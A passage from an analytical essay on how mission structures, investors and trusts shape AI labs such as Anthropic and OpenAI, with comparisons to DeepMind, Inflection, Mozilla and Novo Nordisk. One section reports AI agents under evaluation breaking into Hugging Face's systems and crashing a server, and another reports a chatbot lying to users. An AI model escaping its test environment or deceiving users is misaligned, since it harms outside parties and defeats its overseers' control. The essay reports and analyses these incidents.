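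The Google decision is the more informative of the two. The same regulator later found that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI, so it evidently thought that a large investment and a cloud contract could bring much more influence over one lab than over another. The most obvious difference between the labs is Anthropic's choice of suppliers.

Anthropic was much smaller when the CMA made both decisions. If only 1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from the UK, that would be about $330 million, far above the UK turnover that was too low for the CMA to review Amazon's partnership. And because Google had not yet acquired material influence over Anthropic in 2024, a later deal that gave it this influence could count as a new merger. Microsoft avoided a review partly because it had already acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019. But the CMA normally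 has only four months to act once a deal becomes public, so it can't wait to see how Google's influence develops.

### A shield for the mission, or for the founders?

Anthropic's structure limits investors' power, as its designers said it would. Neither Amazon nor Google can elect a director, and a hedge fund that bought every Class A share on the market would still lose the vote. If the founders want to hold back a dangerous model, no stockholder can replace them for it, so they are better protected than OpenAI's directors.

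The structure works equally well for founders who want to release a dangerous model. Only the trust's directors could then stop them, and the founders could appeal to the employees. The founders also have a financial interest in avoiding delays. The Class F share they control has no claim on profits, but they each own Class A shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price. A delay that reduced Anthropic's value by 10% would cost each of them $2 billion. If they keep their pledge, charities would bear $1.6 billion of each founder's loss and the founder would bear $400 million.

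The founders may be willing to bear that financial cost. They have promised 80% of their wealth to charity, so they are evidently not trying to keep as much money as possible. But a founder who plans to give his money away can still justify seeking a higher share price as good for the world, as the OpenAI Foundation can. Founders also tend to believe in their company. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic's plan depends on using AI to speed up its own AI research, and that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if this failed. A founder who believes that has a reason to keep going apart from the value of his shares.

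So how well the structure serves the mission depends heavily on trustees with no money at stake. In late October 2026, the trust had four trustees for its five seats: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government. They are distinguished and hard to intimidate. But none of them made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz judged the trust a good governance body rather than a safety body. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation now has Kolter and Christiano, who could spot what was missing from a technical report on a new model.

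Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argued that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery" to hold the company to it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposed a practical test of whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The founders could pass that test without the trust by deciding to wait. The trustees will face their own test only if the founders want to release a model and the trust's directors don't, and the trustees will then need all four seats filled.

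## What happened at other mission-led companies with a powerful backer?

An investor in OpenAI or Anthropic may have shares, chips, customers and jobs to offer, so it is hard to tell which one affects the lab's decisions. At four other companies, one source of power stands out.

| Company | Who had formal control? | Main source of power over it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Google | Google's ownership of every share |
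| Inflection | Its own board | Microsoft's ability to hire its staff |
| Mozilla | The Mozilla Foundation | Google's payments, about three-quarters of revenue |
| Novo Nordisk | The Novo Nordisk Foundation | The foundation's votes |

### DeepMind and the promises Google made

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. Google bought the whole company in January 2014 for a reported $650 million. As part of the sale, Google promised the founders that it would not use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes and that it would set up an ethics board to oversee how the technology was used. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a signed agreement gave this board control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built.

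Few founders have kept so much formal control after selling an entire company. But according to the New York Times article *Ego, Fear and Money* (Metz and colleagues, 2023), the ethics board met only once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk took part, and four months later he helped found OpenAI as a competitor to Google.

Nobody has published the 2014 agreement, so we can't tell whether Google broke it. It may have set out what the board would control but not how often the board had to meet or who could call a meeting. Under Grossman and Hart's theory, the owner decides whatever a contract leaves open. After the sale, the founders could withhold only their own work from Google.

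DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to regain some independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). They argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google, Metz and colleagues reported. Google responded by raising pay and share awards for the founders and their staff, and they stayed. Higher pay was a cheap way for Google to keep DeepMind, since its people were the only part of the company that could leave. The founders may have stayed without giving up their principles, because a researcher who believed DeepMind would do the most good with Google's computers had a reason to stay at any salary.

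Google ended the talks in April 2021. According to a news report quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, Google's reason was that a nonprofit-style structure made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its accounts for that year show that Alphabet, Google's parent, waived £1.1 billion it had lent to the lab.

Google's argument is hard to answer on commercial grounds, and it would have become harder every year, because a lab that spends its owner's money while negotiating for independence increases the amount the owner would have to give up. DeepMind's best chance of independence was probably before the sale, when it could still have taken a different offer.

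Singh reported that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work after the talks. The 2014 board, by contrast, had been meant as a check on Google. Two years after the talks ended, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group.

Hassabis lost the argument about formal control but gained far more operational control than he had before. He also kept some freedom to give DeepMind's work away. In July 2021, three months after the talks ended, DeepMind put its predictions of protein structures online for free, although drug companies would surely have paid for them. Google allowed this and was much admired for it, so the release shows that a contented owner can be generous. Only a decision Google disliked would show what Hassabis could do without its consent.

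The military promise is closer to such a test. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. In February 2025 Google dropped its public, company-wide pledge from 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis and one other executive signed the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and work together on national security, so he may have changed his mind. But whatever protection the founders had obtained in 2014 now depended on what Google and its executives thought best.

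### Inflection: a company without its staff

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and founded another lab, Inflection, with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, and its product was Pi, a chatbot meant to be a kind and patient companion. Microsoft invested in Inflection and lent it money, but this time nobody bought the company.

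On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several colleagues. These hires turned out to be almost the whole team. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes four other agreements that came with the job offers.

| Agreement | What it did |
|---|---|
| Licence | Let Microsoft use Inflection's technology, while Inflection kept ownership |
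| Waiver | Paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring |
| Credit | Let Inflection borrow more from Microsoft, with fewer restrictions |
| Transition services | Lent Inflection some of its own former engineers to keep its systems running |

The CMA removed the sums from its decision, but MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* put the deal at $650 million. Inflection had about 70 employees, so Microsoft paid roughly $9 million per employee, not including salaries.

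Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for Inflection's chatbot, Pi, or for Pi's users or brand, because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot. It wanted Inflection's staff, and a licence so that they could use what they knew without being sued. If Microsoft had bought Inflection's shares instead of hiring its staff, it would have taken on the company's charter, along with its duty to balance profit against a public benefit.

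The waiver is the most interesting of the agreements for a mission-led lab. A company and its investors would normally consider suing a competitor that hired away nearly all the company's staff, but Microsoft paid both Inflection and its investors not to sue. Hoffman, who sat on both companies' boards, said that all of Inflection's investors would have a good outcome. No one involved in the deal was responsible for asking whether it was also good for the public, which Inflection existed to benefit.

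The public may not have lost much. Pi had few users, and Inflection was struggling to keep up with better-funded labs. Its founders could reasonably have thought they would reach more people from inside Microsoft. Inflection's directors also had few alternatives, since they could refuse to sign the licence but could not make Suleyman stay.

Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement and turned to selling AI to businesses. In August 2024 it limited free use of Pi to reduce the strain on its chips. It was still a public benefit corporation with its own board and technology, but that November White said it would no longer try to build the next generation of AI models.

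### When does hiring count as a merger?

The CMA opened an inquiry in July 2024 and had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired anything covered by merger law. UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control, and an enterprise means all or part of the activities of a business. A company that buys some desks and hires some programmers has acquired only "bare assets", which don't count as an enterprise.

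Microsoft argued that the inquiry into its hiring from Inflection was an inquiry into ordinary recruitment. It said that each employee had individually chosen to resign and accept an offer, and that the deal did not depend on a minimum number accepting. Some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere, and Inflection still owned its technology and could sell it to anyone.

The CMA looked at the substance of the deal instead of its legal form. It asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it would have by recruiting 70 good engineers one at a time, and whether the extra value came from the fact that they had worked together. It concluded that Microsoft had gained a team with shared knowledge, projects and habits, ready to continue the work its members had been doing at Inflection. AI models go out of date quickly unless the people who understand them keep improving them, so the CMA regarded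 the team as the core of the business. It said that the staff and their know-how would have been enough for the deal to count as a merger even without the licence.

This seems right to me as economics, and the transition agreement supports it. The business had to borrow back its own engineers, which suggests it had lost more than some staff.

The CMA also needed Microsoft and Inflection to have a combined share of at least 25% of some UK market. They met this threshold because the CMA counted OpenAI's ChatGPT towards Microsoft's share, on the grounds that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. Inflection added less than five percentage points.

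That small share is also why the CMA cleared the deal on 4 September. Pi had not kept a growing audience, competitors did not see its emotional intelligence as a threat, and Inflection had barely started on its plans to sell to businesses. Consumers would therefore lose little if Inflection stopped competing.

The decision's reasoning about staff also applies to larger labs. If Microsoft had hired nearly all of OpenAI's employees in November 2023, as it offered to, the CMA could have treated that as a merger too. But the CMA could have objected only on competition grounds, so if it had found plenty of competing chatbots, the loss of the one with a public mission would not have been a reason to object.

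Other companies soon made similar deals. In the summer of 2024 Amazon hired the founders and much of the team of the AI company Adept, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI. Each also took a licence to the company's technology.

Amazon or Google would find it much harder to take over Anthropic this way. Inflection's investors were glad to recover their money, while Anthropic's would want compensation for shares worth well over a trillion dollars. Most Anthropic employees also own some of those shares. A lab is vulnerable to this kind of takeover mainly when it is falling behind, which is also when its directors have the least money to retain staff.

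### Mozilla: no investors, one customer

The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit, owns all of the company that develops the Firefox web browser, so no investor can outvote the foundation, sell shares in protest or ask for a board seat. Mozilla says the foundation "owns and controls" its businesses, which are supposed to reflect the foundation's vision of the internet and earn money for it.

Most of that money comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. In 2006 Google provided 85% of the company's $66.8 million revenue, according to *Mozilla Corporation*. In May 2025 Mozilla's chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, testified that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of this came from Google. Together, these figures imply that Google provided roughly 76% of Mozilla's revenue, about nine percentage points less than in 2006, after two decades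 in which Mozilla tried other products.

In 2014 Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as its default search engine in the United States, for a reported $375 million a year. According to Recode, if another company bought Yahoo and Mozilla didn't want to work with the buyer, Mozilla could leave and Yahoo would still have to pay until 2019. Verizon bought Yahoo in 2017, and Mozilla went back to Google that November.

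The clause protected Mozilla's income, but many users disliked Yahoo and changed the setting back to Google. Mitchell Baker, who led Mozilla, later testified that the move to Yahoo had been a failure. Yahoo was therefore a worse alternative to Google than its offer suggested. An AI lab could face the same problem if it moved its models from Amazon's cloud to a smaller one and its customers preferred to stay with Amazon.

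Firefox has still done things that go against Google's interests. Since 2019 it has blocked many of the cookies that advertisers use to track people across the web, and Google makes most of its money from advertising. When Google restricted the software that the strongest ad blockers relied on in its Chrome browser, Firefox continued to support it. Mozilla's foundation never had to defend these decisions to a stockholder. Google kept paying Mozilla, and the decisions helped Firefox attract people who dislike Chrome, so it isn't clear that Mozilla lost money by them.

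Mozilla's dependence was easiest to see when the US government threatened the payments. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default. The Justice Department asked him to ban such payments. Mozilla, which campaigns for an internet that no single company dominates, argued against the ban. Muhlheim testified that Mozilla would have to make deep cuts and might lose Firefox.

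Mehta refused to ban the payments in September 2025, partly because a ban would harm the companies that received them. He later limited Google's default contracts to one year. That makes it easier for competing search engines to bid. But a company that gets three-quarters of its revenue from one of these contracts now has to renew it every year, and at each renewal it has reason to consider what Google wants.

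In July 2026 enforcers asked an appeals court to reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Mozilla, which isn't a party to the case, responded with a friend-of-the-court brief warning that without Google's money it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). A group of states also asked the court to ban Google from paying to be the default, arguing that it could otherwise keep buying defaults with the profits of its past misconduct, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The Justice Department and Google asked the court to hear the case as early as 9 December.

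Mozilla has a serious argument for its position, though the position is easy to call hypocritical. Firefox's browser engine, the software that turns code into a visible web page, is the only widely used one that doesn't belong to Google or Apple. If Firefox failed, a ruling meant to weaken Google in search could strengthen it in browsers. But Mozilla would have had to make this argument, or one like it, whether or not it was true. An outsider therefore can't learn from the brief what Mozilla's foundation would think about Google's payments if it could afford to do without them.

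### Novo Nordisk: a foundation that replaced a board

The Danish company Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. Through a holding company, the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company's capital but has about 77% of the votes, because most of the foundation's shares carry ten times as many votes as publicly traded shares. The foundation's purposes are to give its companies a stable basis and to support science and humanitarian work.

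In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to change the company's board. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half in a year. The chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, left under pressure in May. In October the company's chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors said they would step down because they couldn't agree with the foundation about the board's future. They had proposed adding some new members, while the foundation wanted faster and more thorough change. In November shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, including its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who became chair of the company.

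The owners of 72% of Novo Nordisk's capital had less than a quarter of the votes, so they could not have stopped this. They could sell their shares, but the company didn't need them to buy new ones.

Like OpenAI's board in 2023, the Novo Nordisk Foundation was a nonprofit body using a clear legal right against the leaders of a very valuable company, but only the foundation succeeded. It had replacements ready and had stated its reasons. Sørensen had run Novo Nordisk for 16 years, so he didn't rely on the people he was replacing to tell him how the business worked. No competitor was offering to hire the entire staff, who couldn't have taken Novo Nordisk's factories and patents with them anyway.

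But the foundation acted because it thought the company was missing out on profit, so most shareholders wanted the same result even if they disliked the method. If the foundation had replaced the directors to sell Wegovy at cost in poor countries, it would have had the same votes but many more opponents. The events of 2025 are strong evidence that votes can be enough to change who runs a company, but they provide no evidence about whether a foundation would use its votes to give up profit.

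### Do foundation-owned companies do well?

Denmark has many foundation-controlled companies like Novo Nordisk, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk, so researchers can compare them with ordinary firms. Economists had expected them to do badly because nobody on a foundation's board gets rich if the company prospers, and no outsider can buy the company and dismiss lazy managers.

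Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied foundation-owned companies for three decades. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that those on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as other companies. Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Supporters of this kind of ownership often cite Danish data in which about 60% of foundation-owned companies last at least 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

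Some of that gap must come from selection. A founder seldom sets up a foundation to own a company that is about to fail, so the foundations start with better companies. A company whose owner isn't allowed to sell it also can't disappear in a takeover, which is how many successful firms end. The finding about performance is more useful because it suggests at least that an owner without a personal profit motive needn't ruin a business.

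In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and Thomsen asked why some of these companies do better than others. They studied 113 Danish companies and measured how separate each foundation was from the company it owned, for example by whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies performed better when they were more separate from their foundations. They proposed that directors who sit only on the foundation's board judge the company as an owner would, while those who also help run it tend to defend their own decisions.

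Hansmann and Thomsen's result is awkward for OpenAI, where nine of the foundation's eleven board members also sit on the company's board, and for Novo Nordisk, which now has the same chair as its foundation. They measured financial performance, and nobody has done a similar study of how well companies keep to a mission. But if directors find it hard to criticise their own business decisions, they probably find it no easier to criticise their own safety decisions.

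### Why AI labs can't simply copy the Danish model

Novo Nordisk made a net profit of about 101 billion Danish kroner in 2024, or roughly $14 billion. It can build factories and pay dividends from its earnings, and the dividends fund its foundation's grants. The foundation can therefore displease every other shareholder without putting next year's research funding at risk.

OpenAI would have needed about $80 billion of revenue in 2026, more than twice what it expected, to cover its spending without outside money or its own savings. Anthropic is closer to covering its spending from revenue, but it has made commitments to suppliers on the assumption that it will keep growing very fast.

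Special voting shares solve only part of this problem. Suppose a foundation owns 24% of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share. For every 100 existing shares, the company could issue another 164 to outsiders before the foundation lost its majority. But a lab raising money this way would still need buyers for those shares, and they could ask for exclusive contracts, early access to models or the right to pay in stages.

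Mozilla never sold shares, but it became dependent on one customer that paid for most of its work. DeepMind's founders had a rich owner and didn't need to raise money elsewhere, but that owner then cited its spending as the reason to keep control. A lab could avoid both positions by growing only as fast as its own profits and a wide range of customers allowed, as Carlsberg could in the nineteenth century. But an AI lab that waited five years to expand, as a brewery can without making worse beer, would no longer be at the frontier. Its founders would have to decide that they could serve their mission without being there, and OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the belief that they couldn't.

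## Have mission structures changed what labs do?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to stay at the frontier, so their missions can matter only through what they do there. The real test of a promise to benefit the public comes when keeping it "becomes costly", as Sarah Kreps of Cornell University put it in the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

The table lists the best-documented decisions in which the mission seems to have conflicted with revenue or with an investor's interests.

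| Date | Decision | Who made it | What it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI lets Microsoft block mergers | OpenAI's executives | Money |
| 2022 | Microsoft tests GPT-4 in India without safety approval | Microsoft | Money |
| 2023–24 | OpenAI refuses its alignment team extra compute | OpenAI's executives | Money |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Anthropic's executives and board | Money, mostly |
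| February 2026 | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Dario Amodei | The mission |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic; no named body | The mission, for two months |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | OpenAI; the safety committee's part is unknown | The mission, briefly |

### Safeguards that didn't bind Microsoft

The earliest conflict came with Microsoft's first investment. During the 2019 negotiations, Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, gave Altman a list of safety demands. His top demand was that OpenAI keep the Charter's promise to help a careful rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he told the New Yorker, in a passage that Mowshowitz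 quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei said Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor, so he isn't a neutral witness, but OpenAI's own memo of June 2019 confirms that Microsoft could block a merger. His figure of 80% seems too high, since OpenAI could still have helped another lab without merging with it. But the provision went into the contract even though the nonprofit had full formal control at the time.

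In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft later said GPT-4 had gone through this process. But in late 2022 Microsoft had already used an early version of GPT-4 to answer some Bing users in India without the board's approval.

Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test, but also that Microsoft didn't tell OpenAI's leaders about it at the time. These claims are hard to reconcile, so it isn't clear what Altman knew. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who later dismissed Altman, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which he hadn't mentioned it. Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4 but later confirmed that it had.

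Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety worker, testified in 2026 that the model itself was not a huge risk. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she worried about the precedent because OpenAI would need reliable safety processes once its models became more powerful. Microsoft had a licence to the model and ran it on its own computers, so it could release it to customers without anyone's help. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

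Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's staff had warned Microsoft to slow down because the chatbot might give inaccurate and strange answers. Early testers had also reported problems, according to Semafor. Within days of the launch, the chatbot was insulting and lying to users, and Microsoft had to restrict it.

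Microsoft wanted to win search users from Google, and waiting would have reduced its lead. OpenAI's staff evidently saw the problem, but OpenAI had just accepted $10 billion from Microsoft and could only give advice. The nonprofit's directors governed OpenAI, but Microsoft was launching the product.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

OpenAI's treatment of its safety researchers is a better test of the nonprofit, because Microsoft didn't decide how to treat them. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to use over four years.

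Fortune (2024) reported that the team often asked for more compute than its quarterly budget allowed and that executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati took part in the decisions. The New Yorker found that the team actually got 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, often on the oldest hardware, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of its investigation.

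The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute as of mid-2023, not a fifth of everything it would buy later. If it meant to spread this evenly over four years, the team was due 5% of the 2023 amount each year. That would be 2.5% of OpenAI's total compute if the total then doubled, and 1.25% if it quadrupled. So on the reading most favourable to OpenAI, 1–2% might have been roughly on schedule.

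OpenAI never published a schedule for providing the computing power it had promised its Superalignment team, so executives could turn down almost any single request without clearly breaking the promise. In May 2024, less than a year into the four-year commitment, OpenAI dissolved the team. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, had warned the directors that the company was putting "the product and revenue above all else".

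The nonprofit's directors could have ordered the executives to provide the compute, but there is no public sign that they did. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority fits this case. A board may vote on a large investment, but it seldom hears about rejected requests for chips, even though enough of them can end a research programme.

### What did the safety committee do after the break-ins?

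By July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had explicit power to halt a release. That month, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings. Stopping would have delayed testing of a valuable new model, but nobody has shown that this was why the tests continued. The staff may not have understood what they were seeing.

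Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) said the committee would oversee the review of the incident. When Fortune (2026) asked whether the models had reached "critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a spokesperson didn't answer and pointed to the same review.

In August OpenAI paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Many research projects involving its next model, Astra, also stayed on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard. OpenAI was using up nearly $900 million in cash a week that year, and it had to pay for its chips whether or not it used them.

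The pause was short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and said it would release Astra "soon". By then it had rated Astra's cyberattack capability as critical. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was supposed to stop developing a model at that level, and it had not yet updated the framework to specify what safeguards would be enough. Customers were using Astra by October.

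OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) set out plans for better security and monitoring, but in September Not For Private Gain was still asking what the committee had done, if anything. The pause is weak evidence of the committee's influence, because an ordinary software company whose product had attacked another business might also have paused, if only for fear of lawsuits.

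OpenAI also broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reasonably defended the change on the grounds that specialists who work beside the engineers may have more influence than a separate team whose warnings nobody acts on. But the change could equally leave no one responsible for the overall risk.

There is no public record that the committee has ever halted a release. It has formally requested two delays, and Kolter, its chair, testified at the Musk trial that its requests for information or more data before a "final review" had delayed a model on many other occasions. This suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before release, rather than stepping in only when it hears of a problem.

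Kolter didn't say how long the delays lasted or whether the executives had wanted to go ahead. A short delay would have been fairly cheap. If a new model added 10% to annual revenue of $35 billion, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $135 million, or about 0.1% of the $130 billion on OpenAI's balance sheet. Executives might accept that without complaint to stay on good terms with the committee, but they would find it much harder to accept cancelling the model.

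### Anthropic's two decisions in one week

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its main safety promise. Two days later it refused a demand from the US government, at considerable risk to its own business.

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training more dangerous models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. On 24 February Anthropic replaced this with a much weaker commitment. It would now consider a delay mainly if it believed both that it was leading the race to build advanced AI and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and its plans for reducing them. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that stopping while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone.

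His argument has some merit. If Anthropic stopped for a year, less careful companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would have less money for safety research and less influence on regulation. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The promise was valuable because it would have applied even when stopping would hurt the company, and the new version drops it in that case. Mowshowitz found the same attitude in the October prospectus, concluding that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

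On 26 February Amodei rejected the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label usually meant for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

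The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he was applying the label. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The contract was worth only about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The label was a much bigger threat because defence contractors might also have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

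OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The company said the contract ruled out similar uses, but it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its Safety and Security Committee reviewed the contract.

Reuters reported in March that some of Anthropic's investors were trying to calm the dispute, and that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept selling Claude to customers outside defence, and Microsoft supported Anthropic in court. If the three companies had withdrawn Claude from their clouds, Anthropic would have lost far more than the contract.

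The refusal may also have helped Anthropic. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart that weekend, and many of the researchers Anthropic wants to hire would have hated the Pentagon's terms. Its revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, to about $11.6 billion, based on combined figures from Mowshowitz and Lévesque. But Amodei couldn't have known this in February. A decision should count as costly if whoever made it had good reason to expect a loss, even if none occurred.

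Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, which any careful supplier might say about its product. His objection to mass surveillance is harder to explain as a concern about reliability, since Claude would probably have been good at it.

Anthropic had the same founders, investors and legal form on both days, so its structure can't explain why it kept one promise and dropped the other. The consequences of keeping each promise explain it better. Refusing the Pentagon meant losing one customer and risking others, while keeping the promise to pause could have meant falling behind the frontier, which Anthropic's founders regard as a failure of the mission.

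### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it had decided not to sell to the public because it was too good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers could exploit them. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use.

This was a real but brief restriction on Anthropic's most capable product. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic would probably say the plan worked, since defenders got a two-month head start and the public version was safer.

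Anthropic gave up less money by restricting access to the model than it might seem. Large models are expensive to run, and a company short of compute can't serve everyone who wants to use them. The restriction also made the model famous and gave Anthropic a reason to work closely with some of the world's largest companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all back Anthropic, were among the first to get access. They had no reason to object, and investors that sell cloud services benefit when their systems are secure.

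Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. Its leaders therefore chose to do more than their own rules required, six weeks after weakening them. This reflects better on the leaders than on the policy, but different leaders could have released the model without breaking a rule.

### Did the Long-Term Benefit Trust play a part?

No public evidence shows that the LTBT caused or changed any of these three decisions. Its directors could not have forced any of them through, because they did not become a majority of the board until a week after the Mythos announcement and had lost that majority by the time Anthropic released Fable 5.

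The trust, whose only job is to protect the mission, had its best opportunity to object when Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Such changes needed the board's approval, and Anthropic's rules required the board to consult the trust first. No trustee has publicly objected. The trustees may have agreed with Kaplan, or privately obtained the new risk reports as a concession.

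It isn't clear that the trust's directors would even vote on a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus for such questions to go to the board. Outsiders have so far had far fewer chances to judge the trustees' character than the founders', and Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

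### Google without a mission structure

Google shows how much restraint a company can exercise without a mission structure. It included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 listing, but the Associated Press notes that the words weren't legally binding.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google staff had expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year, according to leaked emails, but Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract and then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit those principles. It also lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so it might have lost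 anyway.

Google's decision resembles Anthropic's refusal. The customer was the same, the sums were similar for Maven, and Google also gave ethical reasons. But Google had no trust or charity overseeing it and no duty to balance profit against a public benefit.

Google's restraint didn't last. In 2022 it won a share of the contract that replaced the one it had abandoned, and in February 2025 it dropped the pledge on weapons. Google also had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT but kept it from the public, partly because executives feared for the company's reputation. It then released a chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's launch.

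Google's legal form didn't change during these years, but its staff's bargaining power, its competitors and its leaders' opinions did. Similar changes could explain most of what OpenAI and Anthropic have done as well. If a mission structure adds anything, labs that have one should stick to their decisions longer than Google did. Google kept its weapons pledge for nearly seven years, and Anthropic kept its promise to pause for less than two and a half.

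### Does financial interest always win?

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, has made the most direct attempt to answer this question. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, published her study in November 2026.

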